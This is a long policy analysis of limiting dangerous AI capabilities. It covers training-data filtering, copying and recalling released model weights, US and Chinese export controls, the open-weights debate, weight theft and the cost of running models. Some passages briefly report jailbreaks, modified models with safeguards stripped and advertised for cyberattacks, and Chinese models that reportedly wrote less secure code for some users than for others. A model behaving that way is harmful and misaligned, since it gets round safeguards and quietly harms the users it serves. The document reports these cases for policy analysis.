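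Filtering training data also works better for removing facts than skills. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it works for precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, and fails for broad tendencies such as rudeness. The ability to find software flaws is probably closer to a broad tendency, because it draws on a general understanding of code. If a developer removed all the data that contributes to it, the model could no longer program.

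Data filtering is itself dual use. *Position* (2026), a paper on alignment methods as tools of censorship, objects that someone must decide what counts as dangerous, and that the same method can remove a massacre from a model's knowledge of history. A keyword filter can delete particular events with little effort, and better language models are making it easier to remove viewpoints.

Developers of hosted models face a less severe trade-off between safety and medical usefulness. Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered version to the public and a complete one to trusted users, which a developer could make by training the filtered version on the missing material. Maiwald and colleagues describe a related method, in which training confines dangerous knowledge to a small group of weights that the developer deletes from the public copy. Policy can therefore partly control dual-use knowledge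 before release, though not dual-use skills. A government could require such filtering for open-weight models, which would take little extra computing, but it should expect the filtering to delay and inconvenience attackers rather than stop them.

### Whether AI has to be general

Filtering removes one subject from a general model. A more radical option is not to build general models. They are general largely because they are pre-trained on text about many subjects, from tax law to chemistry, and gain some competence in each. A developer could instead use narrower data or train for a single task.

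Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that many separate services could provide the benefits of advanced AI. One might design a circuit, another test it and a third estimate its price. People could combine these services for larger projects without building a single system that pursued its own goals. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, goes further in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He considers systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy the most dangerous. He would cap the compute used to train and run AI and impose the strictest legal liability on developers whose systems have all three properties, but would let powerful tools for particular tasks continue to improve.

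With narrow systems, an auditor would again know what a system is for and could test it against that purpose, which is harder with general models. A failure or theft would also put fewer capabilities at risk. Narrow systems can still be dual-use, as the protein model ESM-2 shows, but a government could apply strict rules to protein models without restricting software that drafts contracts.

The case against narrow systems is mainly economic. Developers can spread the cost of one general training run over thousands of products. Wang and colleagues explain that a company that wants a specialized system for a new task usually has to build it from scratch, whereas it can fine-tune a general model without knowing how it was built. Even the specialist models that DeepSeek merged into V4-Pro started from one general base. Customers also have jobs that span several subjects. An application for a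 drug trial involves chemistry, statistics, law and clear prose, so a user of narrow systems would have to pass the work between them or pay for another system to do so.

General models have also beaten specialised models in the subjects those models were built for. In 2023 Bloomberg described a model with 50 billion weights that it had trained for finance, with general text as about half of the training data. Later that year Xianzhi Li and colleagues found that GPT-4, a general model, did better on several financial tests, though not all. GPT-4 was probably much larger, so its generality may not be the only reason it did better, but the results still show why a bank might buy the general product. Specialised systems remain strong where the data are not ordinary language, as AlphaFold is for protein structures, or where a small model can do a repetitive job more cheaply.

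Generality therefore depends on prices and competition, and nothing in computing requires it. A company that sold only narrow systems would lose customers to its rivals, but liability or a compute cap that applied to every company would change which systems are profitable. Such a rule could not rely on a product's label, because a legal assistant may be a general model with a short instruction to discuss only law. Wang and colleagues count a general model as general even after fine-tuning for one task.

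### Whether wide benefits make restraint impossible

Koonin's beneficial applications argument is based on the fact that limits on AI development would take something useful from somebody. Most countries gave up little of everyday value when they agreed not to build nuclear weapons, but limits on AI would affect medicine, crop yields and weather forecasts. He therefore expects doctors, farmers, teachers and programmers to oppose such limits until governments give in.

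The argument treats the benefits of AI as a single package. People would keep existing models under the regime that Barnett proposes, so a limit would deprive them only of the additional benefits of future ones. Several of Koonin's examples also rely partly on specialised systems. A country could stop the training of larger general models and still improve weather forecasts and software that analyses X-rays. The loss could still be large, because nobody knows which medical discoveries a more capable general model would have led to, but patients rarely campaign for treatments that don't yet exist.

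Koonin says that governments fail to cut emissions because the costs fall now on identifiable groups, while the benefits are vague, distant and shared by everyone. The benefits of future AI for patients and farmers are also spread widely, and many are still to come, so by his own reasoning those groups should be weak opponents of restraint. The costs of restraint would fall most heavily on AI companies, chipmakers and their investors, who are few, rich and easy to organise. They may well be strong enough to defeat it, but a government can deal with a concentrated industry in ways that it cannot deal with the whole electorate, such as by paying compensation or letting existing products stay on sale.

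Some societies have also held back useful technologies for a long time. The European Union has allowed farmers to grow hardly any genetically modified crops since the late 1990s, although farmers elsewhere adopted them widely. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 despite their low emissions. Whether or not these decisions were wise, they count against the claim that a technology's broad benefits always prevent governments from restricting it. These technologies were easier to restrict than AI in some respects, because Europe could import modified animal feed, Germany could buy electricity from its neighbours, and neither decision gave a rival a military advantage.

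That difference suggests that rivalry between states contributes more to the difficulty than the benefits to medicine or farming do. Koonin's paper does not test this directly, but it recounts an episode that fits. President Trump withdrew an ambitious draft order on frontier models, saying he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI, and issued a weaker one in June 2026. Wide benefits make a permanent, worldwide halt harder to sustain, but they do not rule out a temporary limit or one confined to the most capable general models.

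Koonin accepts restraint where the benefits are small and the harm severe. He favours narrow agreements on AI-designed pathogens and on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, modelled on the screening of DNA orders. Each DNA order specifies one sequence, so a company can refuse one order and fill the next. The knowledge in a biology model can't be separated this way, because what helps to design a pathogen also helps to design the vaccine. An agreement on AI-designed pathogens would therefore have to restrict what people do with such models, who may use the strongest ones or what goes into their training data.

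## Copying model weights after release

After a developer releases a model's weights, controlling them depends on how easily people can copy a very large file and whether anyone could find and delete every copy.

### The time and cost of a copy

The size of a weight file depends on the number of weights and the storage each one takes. DeepSeek stored V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion weights in 865 gigabytes, an average of just over half a byte each. Barnett puts the top open-weight models at around 1,000 gigabytes, or 8 trillion bits. Sending a file that size takes 2 hours 13 minutes at one gigabit per second, about 13 minutes at ten, and about 22 hours on a 100-megabit home connection.

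Koonin's claim that people can copy weights in seconds holds only for small models. *Four weeks of open weights* (lvwerra, 2026) tracked fifteen notable releases on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, in June and July 2026. At two bytes per weight, the smallest, with 556 million weights, would take nine seconds to copy over a gigabit connection. The largest, with 952 billion, would take more than four hours.

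Copying model weights costs little at any size. Amazon has long charged a standard rate of about nine cents a gigabyte, or $90 a terabyte, to send data out of its cloud, and storing a terabyte there costs about $23 a month. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that Alibaba raised its cloud storage prices by up to 34 per cent in March 2026, but the same increase at Amazon would add about $8 a month per terabyte. People who download from Hugging Face usually pay nothing beyond their internet bill.

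Training costs far more than copying. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, an earlier and smaller model, used about $5.6 million of chip time. Scaling that figure by the number of operations gives roughly $16 million for pre-training V4-Pro. The chip price and efficiency that Maiwald's team assumed for fine-tuning give about $30 million. Neither estimate includes salaries or failed experiments. Even on the lower estimate, a $90 copy costs less than a hundred-thousandth as much as the original. "Almost free" therefore fairly describes copying the model, but not running the copy, which takes several data-centre chips.

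### Why copying is irreversible

A copied weight file is identical to the original, so the hundredth copy of a copy works as well as the first. Photocopies and cassette tapes, by contrast, lose quality each time they are copied. People can check that a copy is identical by using a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single bit produces a completely different hash, so matching hashes show that nothing has changed.

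Each copy can also become a source of others. If everyone who held a one-terabyte model passed it to one new person over a gigabit connection, a single copy would become 1,024 after ten rounds, in about 22 hours. Similarly, people who download a file through BitTorrent, a common way of sharing large files, send pieces of it to each other, so a court has no central server to shut down.

Model weights are harder to account for than nuclear material because copying a weight file leaves the original in place. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. Stealing that much leaves a store eight kilograms short, and replacing it takes a reactor and a plant to separate the plutonium from spent fuel. Using the material in a reactor or a bomb also consumes it. Nuclear accounting is inexact, and at a plant that handles tonnes of plutonium a year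 the measurement error can exceed eight kilograms, but inspectors still have a total to check against. They have no such total for copies of a weight file, so an inspector who finds some copies cannot tell whether others exist.

### Attempts to recall a model

Meta offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers on 24 February 2023 under a licence that barred commercial use. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that a week later a BitTorrent link to the whole package appeared on the anonymous forum 4chan, and that users put the model on Hugging Face and on the code-sharing site GitHub. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about a repository (a project folder) that helped people download the weights. Meta alleged that most copies of the repository also infringed its rights, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network.

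That removal was large, but GitHub could not take down the BitTorrent link or delete the files on people's disks. Researchers at Stanford had also fine-tuned LLaMA for under $600 to make a model called Alpaca. They took it offline because of safety concerns, but the instructions for recreating it stayed on GitHub, according to the Centre for Future Generations. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor for anyone to download.

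Microsoft's researchers acted much faster with WizardLM-2 in April 2024, deleting the model within hours of its release because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded it and that they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, already had it online. Later that month, *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* (ethanc8, 2024) listed places to find copies, but ethanc8 had not checked them against the originals and advised caution.

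Microsoft released VibeVoice-TTS, a model that can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between four speakers, on 25 August 2025. Eleven days later, because of how people were using the model, Microsoft (2025) disabled the repository until it was confident that "out-of-scope use is no longer possible". In the current notice in *VibeVoice* (2025), Microsoft says only that it has removed the speech-generation code, and the same page still links to a set of the weights. Volunteers preserved the code in a project called vibevoice-community and added unofficial tools for fine-tuning the model. One person who posted the weights on Hugging Face had copied them from another user's re-upload. Microsoft still controlled its next release, a smaller speech model that December. It supplied the voices in a pre-processed form to reduce the risk of deepfakes and asked users who wanted a custom voice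 to contact the team.

The evidence for a 2026 case is weaker. Microsoft released the image model Mage-Flow on 22 July. M-vdBerg's *Mage-Flow* says that Microsoft has since removed the model from Hugging Face, but gives no reason for the removal. It offers an unmodified copy downloaded around 30 July. The MIT licence permits such a copy, so Microsoft could not easily have used copyright against it, the way Meta did against the LLaMA repositories.

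These cases probably make recall look more hopeless than it is, because people notice a failed recall and rarely notice a successful one. An obscure model is lost if nobody downloads it before its developer deletes it. *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a volunteer archive that tries to prevent such losses by rewarding members who share the last remaining copy of a model. Recall is unlikely to work for a model that is dangerous because it is unusually capable, since people would download it within minutes.

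### What hosting platforms can control

Hugging Face holds more than two million models. When it removes one, people who want that specific model can still look elsewhere, but many casual users will choose a different one. Programs that fetch the model from its official address stop working. Copies elsewhere do not receive the developer's updates, and a customer may not find a company willing to run them. M-vdBerg's copy of Mage-Flow, for instance, comes with no support, and no commercial service on Hugging Face runs it.

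Unofficial copies can also be dangerous to the people who download them. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI model and installed software that stole passwords and other data. Researchers found the same kind of software in six more repositories, one of them named after DeepSeek-V4-Pro. By the time Hugging Face disabled the fake OpenAI model, its page had recorded about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. The attackers may have inflated that number to look trustworthy. Even so, a host that waits for complaints may act only after the file has spread.

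Civitai, a site for sharing image models, offers a rough measure of how well removal works. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it banned models that reproduce the likeness of real people, which users had used to make pornography without the subjects' consent. It deleted at least 50,000 of them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, about a tenth of the number deleted. The share still available must be higher, because that count leaves out copies on private disks and other websites.

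The surviving models were also harder to find because the people who re-uploaded them used names such as "Test model", so a user had to know about a separate website that matched each file to the person it depicted. Civitai had made archiving easier by announcing the ban before it deleted the models. A host can make a removal more effective by deleting the models before announcing the ban. It can also block files whose hashes match a banned model, although an uploader can defeat that check by altering one weight slightly.

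Hosts do not always apply their rules consistently. In October 2026 Hugging Face removed a modified version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose maker had stripped out the safeguards and advertised it for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker (2026) found in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that other models with a similar purpose remained. The company had earlier removed models that imitated Xi Jinping singing but left similar ones of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*.

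Law or commercial pressure can change these choices. Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* reports that platforms might let only verified members publish models, to protect themselves from attacks. Independent researchers and hobbyists would then find it harder to take part, which worries Hugging Face's head of public policy. A government could require such checks within its own territory, but an American order would not reach the domestic hosts that developers use in China, where Hugging Face is banned.

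Copying a model within a platform does not protect it from removal by that platform. A volunteer group called backups keeps duplicates of open models on Hugging Face, including one from DeepSeek with 685 billion weights. Its members say the duplicates take up no extra storage, because the site stores identical data only once. The group's copy of the DeepSeek model would survive if DeepSeek deleted the original, but Hugging Face could remove both.

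### Unused copies and old models

Most copies probably sit unused, and users move quickly to newer models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. An irreversible release might therefore matter less each year.

Developers can make released weights outdated sooner by withholding the weights of later models. Alibaba released the weights of two versions of its video model WAN, which people downloaded over 30 million times, but Jordamøn reports that it has offered later versions only as hosted services. The old weights are still available, but they fall further behind Alibaba's best model with each hosted release.

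Whether released weights become less dangerous with age depends on the harm. Old weights soon lose their value to a company or army that wants an advantage over rivals with newer models. A model that finds software flaws also becomes less useful to attackers as defenders repair the flaws it can find. But a model that could help someone design a pathogen would be just as able to do so five years later, and only better vaccines, treatments or screening would reduce the danger. Users can also improve an old model by fine-tuning it or connecting it to a search engine. An unused copy does no harm, but its owner can put it back on the internet in an afternoon.

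### Weights that nobody has released

Keeping weights private avoids public copying, but the developer still holds many copies that an inspector would have to track. Developers train a large model on many groups of chips. Each group typically holds its own copy of the weights and processes different text, and the groups combine their adjustments after every step. If one copy occupied 100 chips, a cluster of 10,000 chips would hold 100 copies. Developers also save checkpoints, which are snapshots that let them resume training after a breakdown. An inspector would have to account for these too, because a checkpoint from late in training can be almost as capable as the finished model.

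If two rival states agreed to delete a dangerous model, each could let the other's inspectors watch it wipe every disk they could find, but neither could prove that it had no hidden copy. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". Tamper-proof records of the whole training run would help, but he notes that someone might still extract the weights through a side channel, a physical trace of computation such as a chip's power use. The developer could do this more easily than an outside thief because it has the machines.

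Deleting weights can still be worthwhile when nobody can verify it. It leaves thieves fewer copies to steal, and within one country a court can question employees under oath and punish a company that lied. Rival governments need stronger assurance because neither can compel the other's officials to testify. Barnett proposes that they monitor what the developer runs on its chips and check for transfers of weights out of its systems, though someone could have copied the weights elsewhere before the monitoring began.

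Barnett accepts that authorities might be able to contain a leak if only a limited group had the weights, but thinks it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had copied them again. LLaMA's licence restricted access to approved researchers, and that restriction failed within a week. Theft may be different. In October 2026 hackers broke into Fireworks, a company that runs and trains open models for its customers, and viewed some customers' unfinished weights, according to Clubic. An intruder who wants a commercial or military advantage has good reason to keep the weights secret, because publishing them would give that advantage away. A government worried mainly about amateurs may therefore still have time to contain such a theft, but containment comes too late if the government fears the state that stole the weights.

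## The decision to release weights

People could freely copy V4-Pro only after DeepSeek posted the weights, so a government that wants to limit copying has to influence the developer before publication. Its power to do so depends on what its law allows and whether that law covers the developers who publish the strongest models.

### Published weights in American export law

The United States controls exports of most commercial technology through the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces. Cremean (2026) explains that American export controls cover information and services as well as goods. Sending a weight file to a customer abroad can therefore count as an export, as can giving it to a foreign national inside the United States (a "deemed export").

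In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration applied these controls to model weights. Its rule required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. This threshold is about ten times the estimate for V4-Pro's pre-training. Developers could not send such weights to the most restricted group of countries, which included China. Elsewhere, only companies based in the United States or a close ally could store them, and their data centres had to meet strict standards for physical security, cyber-security and staff, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

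The rule exempted open-weight models. A developer needed a licence to send a copy to a partner's data centre in India, but not to post the same file publicly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* takes its title from this gap and traces it to a general exemption in the regulations for "published" technology, meaning technology that anyone may obtain and pass on without restriction. Posting a file on a public website is enough to qualify. The same exemption lets a professor publish a paper without asking the Commerce Department.

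The exemption is a regulation, so the department could narrow it, as it has for guns. Since 2020 its controls have covered files that a 3D printer can turn directly into a firearm, even when somebody posts them online. For AI, the Trump administration instead announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the January rule. A year later Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the administration was not enforcing the earlier controls on exporting models.

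A licence requirement for publishing weights would also face a First Amendment challenge. Appeals judges treated source code as speech in the encryption cases. However, a programmer can learn how a method works by reading source code, while a person can learn almost nothing by reading a list of 1.6 trillion numbers. A Lawfare analysis of Bernstein's case argues that there is no general right to distribute weights. Another Lawfare article argues that language models have a good claim to be "pure speech" because they model human expression. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

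In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question open but still recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court set out the usual protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A licensing body must decide quickly, and to refuse a licence it must go to court and prove its case. An agency could probably meet that standard if it had tested a model and found that it gave working instructions for a weapon, but it would struggle if it merely suspected a large model of being dangerous. A rule based only on training compute might fail for the same reason.

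### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. That Friday, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*), so it switched off both models for all customers, including Americans.

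The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence. The department did not have to publish the letter or ask for comments, and the public could read it only after Bloomberg obtained it. ChinaTalk's podcast reported that the trigger was apparently a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) that Amazon's chief executive had phoned the administration about. A second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners. Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

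The government needed only one letter to cut off most of the world's access to a hosted model within hours, although the legal basis for this is uncertain because the weights never left Anthropic's control. Harvard Law Review asks whether a company exports anything when its model answers a question from someone abroad.

The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights, which Lawfare cites as evidence that denying AI to rivals does not keep the United States ahead. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, later called it "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at the time of its release. The directive came too late to have prompted the release, and GLM-5.2 was weaker than Fable 5. But customers who had just lost access to Fable 5 could download a capable model that American officials could not switch off.

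Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models at particular points, although controls on the weights themselves face legal and practical obstacles. According to Dog Shirt Daily's *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle*, his two main examples are the supply of computing power and the services that help users customise models. In both cases, a company keeps serving a customer it can identify and refuse. For instance, a firm that fine-tunes models on its own chips could check who is paying and what data they supply.

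This approach would work better against an army or a large company than against a small group of criminals. The data-filtering experiments showed that some harmful fine-tuning costs less than $100, so a group with its own chips would not need a customisation service. Controls on computing power can still affect future models, because training a new model takes far more of it than fine-tuning an existing one. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that, among other measures, caps the computing power Chinese companies may rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that such rentals supply two-fifths of China's AI compute.

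### The American dispute over Chinese models

On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3. It beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and became the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard, according to the National Law Review. American officials accused Chinese developers of training on the answers of American models, a form of distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested sanctions. The White House preferred banning particular Chinese models to banning all of them, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

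Technology companies opposed restrictions in an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind later signed. Most of the signatories had a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft and Google sell access to them. The Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese models, whose low prices put pressure on both companies.

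Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. The United States has no power to stop Z.ai from publishing a model's weights in China. It could forbid American cloud companies from hosting the model, federal contractors from using it, and Hugging Face, an American company, from distributing it. Most of these companies would comply because they have offices and bank accounts, but a criminal who had already downloaded the weights would keep using them.

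A targeted ban would also need to define the banned model. Alibaba's Qwen family is now the base for roughly 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to the National Law Review. If the government banned one version of Qwen, it would have to decide whether the ban also covered a medical assistant that an American company had fine-tuned from it. A narrow definition would let users avoid the ban by making small changes, while a broad one would affect thousands of ordinary products.

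Such a ban could still serve purposes other than keeping weights from attackers. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites tests in which Chinese models were much easier to jailbreak than American ones, and in which several wrote less secure code for some users than for others. A government might reasonably keep such models out of its own agencies even though anyone can download them.

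### The case for open weights

Open weights make AI cheaper because many companies can sell the same model. Any firm with suitable servers can offer an open model such as V4-Pro, so its price tends towards the cost of running it, as the Manhattan Institute explains. A hosted model has one owner, who can charge more. Chinese models, many of them open, account for about 61 per cent of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. Customers can also run an open model on their own machines, where no outside company sees their data, and keep using a version that suits them after the developer has replaced it.

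Independence from suppliers matters to governments too. At a G7 lunch in June, days after the Anthropic letter, President Macron of France warned that America could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 50 building language models, 40 disclose their method, and 23 of those use an existing open-weight model for at least part of the work. Many governments and universities could not afford to train a comparable model, but they can adapt an open-weight one to a local language or legal system.

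The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* cautions that Europe would replace one dependency with another if it relied uncritically on Chinese open models. The new dependency would be less severe, because Beijing can only withhold the next version of an open model, whereas Washington can withdraw a hosted American model overnight.

Outside researchers also need weights for some of their work, such as studying how a network represents a concept, testing whether a safeguard survives fine-tuning, and repeating an experiment years later on exactly the same model. A developer could give selected researchers similar access to a hosted model, but those researchers would need permission from the company whose product they wanted to criticise. The experiments on data filtering described earlier were possible because the researchers could retrain the models themselves.

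There is also a political argument against keeping all model weights closed. If only a few companies hold the strongest models, those companies and their governments decide who may use them and for what. Just Security adds that an American retreat from open models would probably not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese ones.

These are good reasons to have open models, but most of them do not require a developer to publish its most capable model as soon as it finishes training. A ministry that wants a chatbot in its own language can use a year-old model. The argument from competition is the main exception, because old models do little to hold down the price of the newest ones. Some proposals try to keep most of the benefits while delaying the riskiest releases. Özcan and colleagues would tie release to demonstrated safety. The Manhattan Institute would let American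 laboratories cooperate on security without antitrust liability if they published capable models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes bans but also argues against exempting open models from the safety duties that apply to closed ones.

Identity checks for downloaders are less promising. According to an older article in Just Security, they would destroy the core of open access and do little about domestic misuse. They would also fail as soon as one approved user shared the weights, as happened with LLaMA.

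### China's policy on openness

Because Chinese companies publish the strongest open models, the Chinese government has more influence over what the world can download than the American government does. On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Many listeners took this as an endorsement of open weights. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the phrase goes back to a 2017 plan, written before modern language models existed, and that Xi also called for "security and controllability". Webster thinks the government wanted both and had not yet decided how to balance them.

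Webster is confident that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights. He infers that it did not consider V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, and suggests several reasons why it tolerated them. Open releases put Chinese technology into products around the world, attract investors and staff to start-ups, and undercut expensive American rivals. China is also short of advanced chips, so its developers would find it hard to serve every foreign user while training new models, whereas foreigners who download the weights supply their own chips.

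Some observers expect Beijing to act once dissidents can use open models against the Communist Party. Webster doubts this, because people in China must verify their identity to reach a large audience online, and running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars of hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger.

By late July China's Ministry of Commerce was reportedly discussing export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai), according to Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. On 16 October the ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of restricted exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), developers would need a licence to export the weights of any model that used at least 10²⁶ training operations,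 has at least two trillion weights, or ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule, which would cover large or highly ranked models only if their training used data that China considers important to its security or economy.

On ChinaTalk's reading, V4-Pro is below both numerical thresholds, though it might qualify through its ranking. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10²⁶ operations, but four had at least two trillion weights, including Kimi K3. More models would meet the thresholds over time, since Alibaba plans some with five to ten trillion weights. A developer could stay under the size threshold by building a slightly smaller model, or could publish a large one before the rule takes effect.

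In the United States, publishing weights takes them outside the export regulations. The Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public, but a developer would apparently need a licence to publish a new model that it covers, although the ministry promises to grant one automatically for open-source work once the developer registers it, as Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* concludes that little would change at first, but that Beijing could later slow or stop releases by withdrawing the automatic approval.

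The draft does not restrict websites and apps, so foreigners could still use Chinese models through them, according to Shivam (2026) in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. Beijing would keep control over that access, as Washington did over Fable. The ministry accepted comments on the draft until 15 November. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats the draft as a possible departure from China's long support for open models. The temporary registration requirement, which took effect immediately, already gives the government a record of what companies plan to send abroad.

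### What a ban could gain

The value of a ban on releasing weights depends on how soon someone else will publish an equally capable model. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that since January open models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months. In July the UK's AI Security Institute put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. In May CAISI placed V4-Pro about eight months behind, and in July it judged GLM-5.2 comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which it described as about six months old.

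These estimates are imprecise. Opus 4.6 came out in February, only about four months before GLM-5.2, so the result depends partly on whether testers count to a model's release date or the test date. The estimates are also based on models that outsiders can use, and a laboratory may have a better one that it has not released.

Suppose an American developer trains a model that can find serious flaws in common software, and Chinese companies publish the weights of an equally capable one four to seven months later. If the United States prohibits the American developer from releasing its weights, attackers would have to wait at least four months for a copy they can run without supervision, which would give defenders with access to the hosted model a head start. A head start of that length would be far too short to develop, test and distribute a vaccine against a new pathogen, so the same ban would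 do much less to protect against biological weapons.

An American ban on releasing weights would achieve less than it appears to, because leading American developers already keep their best weights private. It would change nothing unless one of them intended to publish a model stronger than the best Chinese release. A Chinese ban would have more effect, because it would stop the release of the strongest open models. Comparable open models would then come later, from the next-best developers in the United States, France or elsewhere. American companies might also publish more to win the customers that Chinese companies had left.

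If both governments restricted releases, companies in one country could not replace the models withheld in the other. The delay would then depend on how soon a third country could train a comparable model or somebody stole or distilled one. It could last much longer than four months if training remained expensive and both countries kept their lead in chips and expertise.

A joint limit on publishing weights would be easier to monitor than a limit on training, because both governments can see a public release, while a training run can take place in secret. But neither government could reverse a breach. One could also leak a model and blame hackers, and the other might never learn the truth.

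China would probably give up more than the United States under an agreement to restrict open weights. Open weights help China win foreign users despite its shortage of chips, while American companies already earn money from hosted models. The United States might therefore have to offer something in return, and the most obvious concession, easier access to chips, would undo its controls on computing power. In 2026 the two governments were acting separately. China was preparing to restrict which models could leave the country, and the United States was considering which Chinese models to keep out.

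### Theft of private weights

A ban on publication does not stop spies or criminals from stealing weights a developer keeps private. Just Security (2024) reported that developers of closed models were investing heavily to prevent such theft. The incentive to steal weights grows with the cost of training an equivalent model.

In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which set out five levels of protection. The first would stop most amateurs, the third would stop most criminal groups and many dishonest employees, and the fifth would withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND thought developers could not yet reach the fifth level and would need help from national security agencies to do so.

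Developers have since improved their defences. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter security for Claude Opus 4, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights. Such limits slow theft because weight files are large. If a network let out only one gigabyte an hour, a thief would need 36 days to remove V4-Pro's 865 gigabytes, which gives the developer time to notice. Anthropic designed these protections mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not claim that they would stop a state determined to attack it. The intrusion at Fireworks in October 2026 showed that attackers can also reach weights through a company that trains models for others.

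A rival government is the hardest thief to stop because it may value a model enough to spend years stealing it and already has the data centres to run it.

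## Computing cost as a limit on the spread of AI

Most people who download a model's weights have no data centre, unlike a government that steals them. The cost of running a model barely restricts who can own it or use it for a single task, but it limits how many copies anyone can run at once. AI differs in this respect from the encryption software of the 1990s. Any home computer could run PGP, so anyone who had it could encrypt as many messages as they liked.

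### The cost of running a large open model

A model whose weights take up one terabyte, a little more than V4-Pro's, needs eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. Each chip has 141 gigabytes of the fast memory that has to hold the weights, so seven would hold only 987 gigabytes. Eight chips leave 128 gigabytes to store the text that the model is processing.

*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) gives the median price of renting one H200 chip in November 2026 as $4.61 an hour. At that price, eight chips cost about $37 an hour, or $323,000 for a year of continuous use. Listings ranged from $2.09 to $13.78 per chip per hour, so a year's use of eight chips could cost from $146,000 to $966,000. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, lists eight H200s at $50.44 an hour but charges less than half as much if the customer lets it interrupt the work.

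One machine can serve many users because each time its chips fetch weights from memory, they can use those weights to continue many conversations. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. If the machine can run 50 agents at once, each costs about 74 cents an hour.

| User | Agents running at once | H200 chips | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
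| A person with a one-hour task | 1 | A share of 8 | $0.74 |
| A firm | 5,000 | 800 | $32 million a year |
| A state | 5 million | 800,000 | $32 billion a year |

The number of agents per machine is an assumption. Agents that read long documents need more memory, so a machine could run fewer of them. A large, well-tuned service could run several times as many per chip. At 500 agents per machine, the state would need 80,000 chips and $3.2 billion a year.

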